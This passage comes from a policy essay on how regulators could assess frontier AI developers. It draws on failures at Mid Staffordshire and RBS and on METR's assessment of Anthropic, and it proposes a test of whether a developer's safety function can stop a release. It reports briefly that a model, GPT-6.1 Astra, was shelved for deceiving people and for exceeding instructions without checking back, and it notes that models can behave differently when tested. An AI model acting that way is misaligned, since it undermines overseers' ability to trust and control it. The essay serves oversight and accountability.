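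The supervisors judged RBS's managers informally. They asked colleagues who had known a new manager in earlier jobs, and they noticed who engaged with the FSA's current priorities. Managers who engaged well tended to look competent, so the method favoured people who were easy to deal with. That trait is useful in a manager, but it is weak evidence that she can control a bank's risks.

By 2003 the supervisors had identified one of the right concerns, that RBS's chief executive might be too dominant for others to challenge. From 2004 they asked to meet the non-executive directors one at a time, in private. RBS allowed this only for the chairman and the head of the audit committee, and other big banks didn't routinely hold such meetings either. The supervisors also considered ordering an independent review, but dropped the idea partly because a group of directors told them that the board did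 challenge the chief executive, and gave the example of an online banking proposal it had stopped.

In October 2006 the FSA closed the issue. It had never seen a full set of RBS's board papers, and it relied partly on the bank's spoken assurance that a review of the board had gone well. A year later, the FSA's list of issues the bank had to act on was down to 16, from 42 in 2005. The accompanying letter excluded the risks of RBS's takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, which had just gone through. RBS had launched its bid after receiving what the FSA describes as "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information from ABN AMRO.

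The law did not require the FSA to approve the takeover, and the FSA regarded strategy as the board's business, so it didn't assess whether the takeover was too risky. Politicians also wanted light regulation. In 2005, to reassure the prime minister that the FSA was not heavy-handed, its chairman pointed out that only six people supervised HSBC, another giant bank. His successors later called such small teams severely deficient.

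### Which cause mattered most

One way to separate the causes is to imagine that each regulator had changed only one thing. The answers in this table are judgements, since nobody can rerun either case.

| What the regulator changed | Mid Staffordshire | Royal Bank of Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about the main danger | Would probably have found that nobody knew what safe staffing would cost | Might have exposed the risks of the takeover, but the capital rules still allowed it |
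| Checked documents and assurances against practice | Interviews with ward nurses might have contradicted the board | Board papers and private interviews might have shown whether directors challenged the chief executive |
| Stopped relying on others | A check with the Healthcare Commission in January 2008 would probably have stopped the approval | Would have had to test the work of the bank's own auditors and risk managers, for which it lacked the staff |
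| Used more or better assessors | A clinician could have challenged the death figures, but another accountant might not | A bigger team could have examined the investment bank, if the FSA had made that a priority |
| Been readier to act | Could have postponed approval because of the missed targets | Could have ordered the independent review |

Monitor's most damaging mistake at Mid Staffordshire was asking the wrong question, because this led to several of its other mistakes. It was mainly interested in money, so it sent accountants and did not treat a call to the quality inspectors as essential. Francis also found it hard to avoid the conclusion that Monitor's focus on finance explained why it did not call them.

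At RBS, the priorities and the shortage of staff made each other worse. The FSA's managers considered the supervisory team strong and experienced, and the later review found that the team had mostly done what they expected. Cleverer supervisors would therefore have changed little. The capital rules were a separate problem that no assessment of the bank's managers could have fixed. Under the stricter rules that followed the crisis, RBS would have needed core capital of at least 9.5% of its risk-weighted assets to avoid limits on its dividends. By the same measure, it had about 2% at the end of 2007.

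### Allowing for hindsight

Public inquiries investigate only the hospitals that regulators were wrong to approve. By August 2009 Monitor had authorised 122 foundation trusts, and the Francis inquiry examined one of those decisions, Mid Staffordshire, in detail. Monitor approved four other hospitals at the same meeting. At one of them, a coroner had criticised staffing on the children's wards, and there had already been 18 cases of a serious infection against a limit of 12 for the year. The inquiry declined to judge whether that approval was right.

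Warning signs that look obvious after a disaster may be common at sound organisations too. Suppose 100 hospitals apply for approval and five of them are dangerous. The signs appear at four of those five and at 30 of the 95 sound ones. Anyone who later investigates a dangerous hospital will probably find the signs and wonder how the regulator missed them. But if the regulator had refused every hospital with the signs, it would have rejected 30 sound hospitals along with the four dangerous ones.

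Some criticisms do not depend on hindsight, because the regulators had made them beforehand. Monitor's chairman wrote in 2005 that the Healthcare Commission should pass on its concerns, and the FSA's supervisors asked for private meetings with directors years before RBS failed. In both cases, the regulator had not done something it already considered important.

### Do such assessments predict safety?

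The scores that other assessors gave these two organisations give little reason to rely on such scores. Shortly after the December meeting, Monitor learned that the NHS's insurance body had given the Stafford hospital high marks for governance and workforce competence. The FSA's risk scores for RBS stayed close to its scores for RBS's competitors for most of the period, and it didn't rate any of the largest British banks as high risk until May 2008.

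Two cases can't establish whether assessments work in general. Restaurants provide better evidence, because there are many of them and they make people ill fairly often. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) examined 167,574 inspections in Tennessee. Restaurants that had outbreaks scored about the same on average as restaurants with no reported outbreak. The scores also depended heavily on the inspector, with individual inspectors' averages ranging from 69 to 92 out of 100.

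Hospital studies give a slightly better result. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 hospitals that had private accreditation with 1,063 that state agencies inspected instead. Among older patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at the accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the state-inspected ones. After common operations, the figure was 2.4% in both groups. All the hospitals had one kind of assessment or the other, so the study can't show what would happen without either.

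Some evidence supports the use of surveys to assess safety culture, the shared habits and attitudes that affect how people deal with danger. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) surveyed 2,876 workers at 63 American nuclear sites. Sites with better survey results tended to do better on other safety measures at around the same time, but the evidence that the survey predicted later performance was more tentative. A good year might also make staff feel better about safety, so the survey may partly record recent success.

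An inspection can be useful even if its score predicts nothing. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied workplaces that California's safety agency had picked at random for inspection. Their injury rates fell by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces that the agency had not picked. If a company fixes a fault that inspectors found, its low score is followed by a good safety record, and the score looks like a bad prediction because the inspection worked.

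None of these studies measured disasters on the scale that regulators of nuclear power or AI worry about. Suppose that a bad rating meant a 2% chance of disaster each year and a good one meant 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 2,300 years of records for each group, added up across the organisations in it. With six AI developers, collecting those records would take around 770 years.

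Validation is therefore practical only for results that occur more often, such as how quickly a team contains an incident or how many planted faults it finds. A regulator could record its assessors' prediction before each drill and compare it with the result. After a few dozen drills, the regulator would know whether those predictions were reliable, but it would still have to assume that teams that do well in drills also do well in a catastrophe.

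### Why a safety culture can't be installed

Even after its reforms, the FSA still doubted that anyone had a rigorous way to assess a firm's culture. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) goes further and warns AI developers against treating a safety culture as a tool with predictable effects. It cites the sociologist Susan Silbey, who noted that engineers often talk about culture as if they could install it like an operating system. A company can buy training and write a policy on speaking up, but whether a junior engineer can stop a senior one still depends on who has power, what the company rewards, and whether it has decided in advance to accept the loss that stopping would cause.

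Appointing an official critic has the same weakness. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a person told to play devil's advocate had little effect when the disagreement wasn't sincere or when the others saw it as a formality. They also describe a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank, which showed that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after interest rates rose. An assessor who asked only whether the bank ran stress tests would have learned that it did, but not how it responded to the results.

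Culture still matters despite this warning. Kroll and colleagues accept that some team training can substantially improve safety, particularly when it helps people overcome barriers of rank. But the warning means that, for an assessor, a culture programme is only paper evidence until the company has accepted an objection against its own interests.

### Who could assess AI developers

The European AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the bodies that might do this work. The European Commission set it up in May 2024 and planned for more than 140 staff to cover all the office's work, which includes encouraging the use of AI as well as supervising the riskiest models. To give each of the six companies in the White House Accord a team as large as the one the FSA had for RBS in 2011, the office would need 138 people, almost all of its planned staff.

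RBS had far more employees than OpenAI or Anthropic, so 23 supervisors isn't a target. But an agency's total headcount can be misleading. The FSA was large but assigned only four and a half people to RBS. The AI Office should publish how many people it assigns to each developer, and how many of them can examine a company's staffing and management as well as its models.

The UK AI Security Institute has more obvious technical expertise. It began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million, and its researchers did most of the work on the sandbagging exercise. Its 2025 job adverts said most offers were between £65,000 and £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but well below what leading developers pay. With that expertise, the institute could avoid Monitor's mistake of sending people who don't understand the subject. But the government set it up without a legal power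 to enter a company or see its records, so a developer could refuse it a private interview, as RBS refused the FSA.

The closest equivalent in the United States is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the department created in June 2025 by renaming and redirecting the US AI Safety Institute. Its original job was to test models under voluntary agreements with developers. The department also told it to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. The FSA similarly had to consider London's competitiveness while supervising its banks. A body with both roles can still do honest technical tests, but it may find it harder to tell an important company that its management isn't good enough.

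The state offices in California and New York would start with less expertise in AI. New York's office may be able to borrow bank examiners who know how to question a board, but those examiners would need help from technical experts to recognise a bad answer about a model.

Europe therefore has the legal power, Britain has much of the technical skill, and New York has experience of examining companies. Sharing the work would make sense, but Monitor and the Healthcare Commission had an agreement to share information, and it failed because nobody had to use it. From July 2008, after the mistake at Stafford, the commission confirmed in writing whether it had concerns about each applicant. By 2009 it was updating its report just before Monitor's decision. AI regulators could require the same written confirmation from the start, and not assume that another agency has no concerns because it hasn't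 raised any.

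## What would an assessment of a frontier developer look like?

The closest existing example is an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an AI safety research organisation. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks at the company investigating how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, together with a review of what Anthropic had told the public about this in August. Neither document is about staffing or authority, but METR tested a company's claim about itself against internal records and interviews, which is much of what an organisational assessor would have to do.

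### METR's access and method

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in as it prepared to sell shares to the public. METR runs on donations and took no payment. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a news summary, reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people. METR held around 15 interviews and read internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. British Energy's auditors interviewed more than 250 people, but their question was much wider.

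Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In mid-October, the company announced "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff got company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

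METR's main measurement used an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

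Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the figure may not apply to messier work.

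In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a very different number, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to give this little weight, because a researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still wait weeks for a training run. An organisational assessor will hear similar answers, such as managers' impressions that safety objections always get a fair hearing, and will need to check them against records.

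### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. The figure matters because a doubling is part of the threshold for dramatically faster progress in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) sets out the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

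The private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, and the true figure could plausibly be above two, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with that number, but "roughly two" would have been far more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, and also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

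Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the project or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 filing that it had, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. It had told investors the week before that this might happen soon, so outsiders can't tell whether METR's review made a difference.

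METR's earlier review shows how much the access mattered. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. An updated version of the review adds that the report depended substantially on evidence the public couldn't see. With access in November, METR could also say what the right conclusion probably was, and that the company's private account differed from its public one. Any assessor could easily check for such differences by asking for the internal version of each public claim and comparing the two.

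### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not describe. Readers therefore know where they are taking METR's word.

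A different restriction is more worrying for an organisational assessor. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A safety team without enough computing power can't finish its tests, however many people it has. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how a company allocates its computing power and letting outside evaluators monitor them, so the company doesn't seem to object in principle. The reason may be mundane, such as a lack of time. But METR was there by invitation and had to accept the decision, whereas a regulator with the power to demand records could have insisted on the check.

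Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges wrote this in September, before METR criticised the August report. That criticism shows that an invited evaluator can publish something its host would probably prefer to leave out. But Gyges is right about Anthropic's power over METR, and METR itself notes that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

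### Testing one claim

A regulator could use similar access to test a developer's claim that its safety function can stop a release. Three assessors could probably do this in about four weeks, although nobody has tried.

The claim is too vague to test, so the assessors should first have the developer specify who can stop what, and who can overrule them. A testable version would be "The head of safety can prevent any model from reaching anyone outside the company, and nobody can overrule her." If the chief executive can overrule her, the developer should state that exception in the claim. The phrase "anyone outside the company" is important because it includes customers who get an early preview.

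The assessors would then request:

- the rules on who approves a release, including any held by the board or a parent company
- a list of everyone whose account has the technical permission to release a model
- every release date planned in the past 18 months, including those that later changed
- the test results, draft risk assessments and dated approvals for each release
- all recorded objections, waivers and exceptions
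- the bonus criteria for the people who approve releases.

The list of accounts that can release a model is easy to forget. If 30 engineers have that access and the software doesn't check for the head of safety's approval, her authority depends on all 30 remembering to ask her.

Staff should be interviewed separately, starting with the most junior, so that the assessors know what happened in particular cases before they interview the executives.

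| Person | Question | What to check the answer against |
|---|---|---|
| Release engineer | Who can tell you to stop, and who can tell you to carry on anyway? | The list of permissions |
| Tester | What is the worst result you have reported, and how did the final report describe it? | Raw results and earlier drafts |
| Product manager | What happens to your bonus if a launch slips by a month? | Bonus criteria |
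| Head of safety | Which release did you want to stop but didn't? | Messages from that week |
| Chief executive | Which safety objection did you reject, and why? | The head of safety's account |
| Director who oversees safety | Did you hear about that objection before the release or after it? | Board papers |
| Former employee | Did you ever decide that objecting wasn't worth it? | What current staff say |

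### Which past decisions to sample

Suppose the developer made 20 releases in 18 months, and in three of them managers went ahead without resolving an objection. If the assessors reconstruct five releases chosen at random, they have a 60% chance of picking at least one of the three. With ten releases, the chance rises to 89%. The assessors should therefore check the dates and approvals for all 20, and reconstruct at least ten in detail. They should add every release that the developer delayed or cancelled, since it will probably want to discuss them.

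The best-known candidate is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

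This is good evidence that OpenAI will cancel a planned release after poor results in its own safety tests. The decision came about two months after the company reportedly moved its safety team under a vice-president of research, so that change did not prevent it.

The cancellation is much weaker evidence that the safety function can stop a release. Jain explained the decision, but the public statements don't show who made it or whether anyone argued against it. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so the sales team may have been just as keen to drop it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it still had plenty of new models to sell. The timing also made caution easier, since OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after the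 incident on 20 September and signed the White House Accord the day after confirming the cancellation.

One decision can be weak evidence of who has the power to stop a release. In a hypothetical example, an assessor who hasn't yet heard about the cancellation thinks it equally likely that the safety staff can stop a release themselves and that they need the chief executive's agreement. A company of the first kind would cancel a model this bad 90% of the time. A company of the second kind would still do so 60% of the time, because the chief executive doesn't want to sell a deceptive product either. The cancellation then raises the probability that the safety staff can stop a release themselves from 50% to only 60%.

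An assessor could learn much more from the internal records. They should find out who first proposed the cancellation, who opposed it, and whether staff could keep using the model inside the company. They should also compare these records with those for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, to check whether the later model passed because it behaved better on the same tests. If somebody lowered the standard between the two decisions, the September cancellation is weaker evidence. The assessor should also examine the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested, according to its chair's testimony in May.

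### A drill and a search for contrary evidence

The drill would be a rehearsed launch on a copy of the release system that serves no real users. The evening before the launch, a tester receives a prepared result suggesting that the model hides a dangerous ability. The head of safety is out of contact. Observers record how long the warning takes to reach her deputy, whether the deputy can block the launch, and whether the software then prevents the model's release. Finally, a product executive who knows about the exercise tells the release engineer to go ahead because customers are waiting, and the engineer should refuse.

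A drill can reveal a missing deputy or a faulty control, but it can't reproduce the pressure of losing real money. Regulators have to look at the developer's past decisions for evidence of how it acts under that pressure.

The assessors should also try hard to prove the claim wrong. They could look for models that reached customers as a "preview" before anyone approved them, tests that staff repeated until the model passed, and thresholds that changed after a bad result. They should find out what later happened to the people who objected. If there were no objections in 18 months, probably only private interviews would show whether the models were fine or staff had learned to keep quiet.

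They may also find people who had the power to stop something and chose not to use it, like the OpenAI responders who let a suspicious test continue in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. That failure of judgement doesn't disprove a claim that staff had the authority to intervene, but it shows that such authority isn't always enough to prevent an incident.

### Pass, conditional pass or fail

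| Result | What the assessors would need to find |
|---|---|
| Pass | The rules, permissions and interviews agree. At least one stop held when it cost the company a lot. Nobody released a model over an open objection. The drill worked with the head of safety away. |
| Conditional pass | The authority works, but there is a gap that nobody has yet used to get round an objection and that the company can close by a fixed date, such as a missing deputy or a preview route that skips approval. |
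| Fail | Someone released a model over an open objection, or the release engineers would obey a product executive instead of the head of safety, or the company withheld the records needed to check. |

The assessors shouldn't average these findings, for the same reason ONR didn't average its ten topics at Sizewell C. A young company that has never faced a costly decision could get a conditional pass at best, with a reassessment after its first serious objection.

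In an invented case, the safety staff objected to four of the 20 releases. The company delayed three, one by six weeks while a competitor launched. It gave the fourth model to 500 customers as a preview while the objection was still open. The deputy passed the drill, blocking the launch in 40 minutes. The developer still fails, because the model reached people outside the company even though the head of safety had tried to stop it. If the preview route had existed but nobody had used it to release a model despite an open objection, the result would have been a conditional pass.

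### Acting on the findings without a licence

The assessors could still give this developer conditions with deadlines, such as 14 days to put previews under the same approval rule, 30 days to limit the technical permission to release models, and 60 days to repeat the drill. The assessors would then check the next three releases.

Regulators should publish the exact claim they tested, the result, the conditions and the company's reply. Like METR, they should list the kinds of evidence they couldn't describe. They should also set the date of the follow-up report in advance and publish it then even if the company has done nothing, since a company can easily wait for the public to lose interest in an unfavourable report.

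Some existing law would help. If the developer wrote the conditions into its published safety framework, California could fine it for breaking them. The European AI Office could use the findings to decide which documents to demand. But the developer could refuse to take part, or not invite the assessors back.

A licence would shift the burden of proof to the developer. Before starting its next large training run, the developer would have to show that its safety function could stop a release, and it couldn't drop an awkward part of the assessment halfway through. The regulator could visit uninvited and block the run until the developer met the conditions. The duty would continue after a change of chief executive, and a new owner would have to show it was fit to take over. However, a licence looks like a guarantee, so if the assessors were wrong, it would give the public false assurance, as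 Monitor did to patients in Stafford.

### Limits of the nuclear analogy

Many of the methods behind this assessment come from nuclear power, but the comparison is weak in important ways. Engineers understand what can go wrong in a reactor well enough to list the tasks that prevent it, and nobody can yet do this for a frontier model. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run the model anywhere, while a reactor stays where it was built. Shutting down a model could interrupt a service that only its developer provides, whereas other power stations can supply the same electricity when a reactor shuts down. Unlike reactors, models can also behave differently when they are being tested.

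These differences most weaken methods that depend on knowing the hazard, such as calculating how many testers a company needs. They have little effect on the assessment of stop authority, because an assessor doesn't need a theory of how models fail to find out whether an engineer would obey the head of safety. Boeing, RBS and the hospital at Stafford had very different hazards, yet in each case information or objections failed to change a decision, so the problem isn't unique to nuclear power.

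The analogy would be dangerous if people took passing the assessment to mean that the developer's models were safe, because a company could have an excellent procedure for stopping releases without knowing which ones to stop.

### Regulating developers or models

Testing models is more direct than assessing the developer's organisation, and a regulator with few experts should probably spend most of their time on it. The organisation still matters because someone has to act on the results. When GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests, for example, OpenAI had to decide what to do about it.

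Tests of a model can also miss faults in how a company runs it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous content. The company took eleven months to notice the gap. A test of the classifier might have found it, but wouldn't have explained why the company missed it.

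The case for assessing a developer's organisation is part of a wider argument for regulating developers as entities, with legal duties on the company that cover everything it does with its models. OpenAI's incidents in July and September happened during evaluation and training, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would have missed both. The same managers, security staff and monitoring systems serve one model after another, so one assessment of the company could cover several releases. If METR is right that progress has doubled in speed, a regulator that reviews models one at a time will have less and less time for each.

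The case against entity regulation is also strong. The danger depends on what a model can do, so a small company with a very capable model could be as dangerous as a large one, and a rule based on revenue or spending would miss the small company. If a developer publishes a model's weights, its ability to supervise that model stops mattering much, because anyone can run a copy. Entity regulation also gives officials access to personnel files, board papers and private messages, which a government could use against a company it disliked.

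The best approach is to regulate any company that trains a sufficiently capable model, whatever the company's size, and to examine both the company and its models. California's law already works roughly like this, with a threshold for computing power and heavier duties for companies with high revenue. The regulator would need to assess a model more thoroughly before a developer published its weights, since nobody could recall them afterwards. To limit political misuse, the law could restrict inspectors to records relevant to a named safety claim and let the company appeal.

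### Paperwork, secrecy and speed

Large companies are good at producing documents, so an assessment that rewarded documents would favour them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. This is a useful way to find out what companies have promised, but a company could improve its result just by writing its framework better. However good its documents are, a company can't pass the assessment of stop authority unless past decisions and a drill support them.

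A small developer might do well on this test, because the head of safety may sit next to the engineer who releases the model. The developer could also use ordinary emails as evidence instead of writing a manual. But four weeks of assessment would take up a bigger share of its staff's time than at Google. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage, but not remove it, by using a smaller sample for a company with few releases.

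Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle here than they were for METR. METR was studying how Anthropic makes its models better, which is what competitors most want to know. An assessor of stop authority mainly needs names, dates and arguments, and can read the sensitive test results at the company's offices. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated there that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. If a company does withhold essential evidence, someone needs the power to compel it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena METR's full report. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

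The last objection is that the company will have reorganised before the assessors finish. METR published a week after its work at Anthropic ended, so a report doesn't have to take months. The assessors can also tell the company about a serious fault on the day they find it. But OpenAI merged its safety and research teams in a single month, and a June finding about who could stop a release might have been wrong by August. The assessors should therefore date each result and list the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new head of safety, a different reporting line or a new way of releasing models. After any of these, they could spend a few days repeating the drill and the interviews with the people affected, and leave the rest of the assessment in place.
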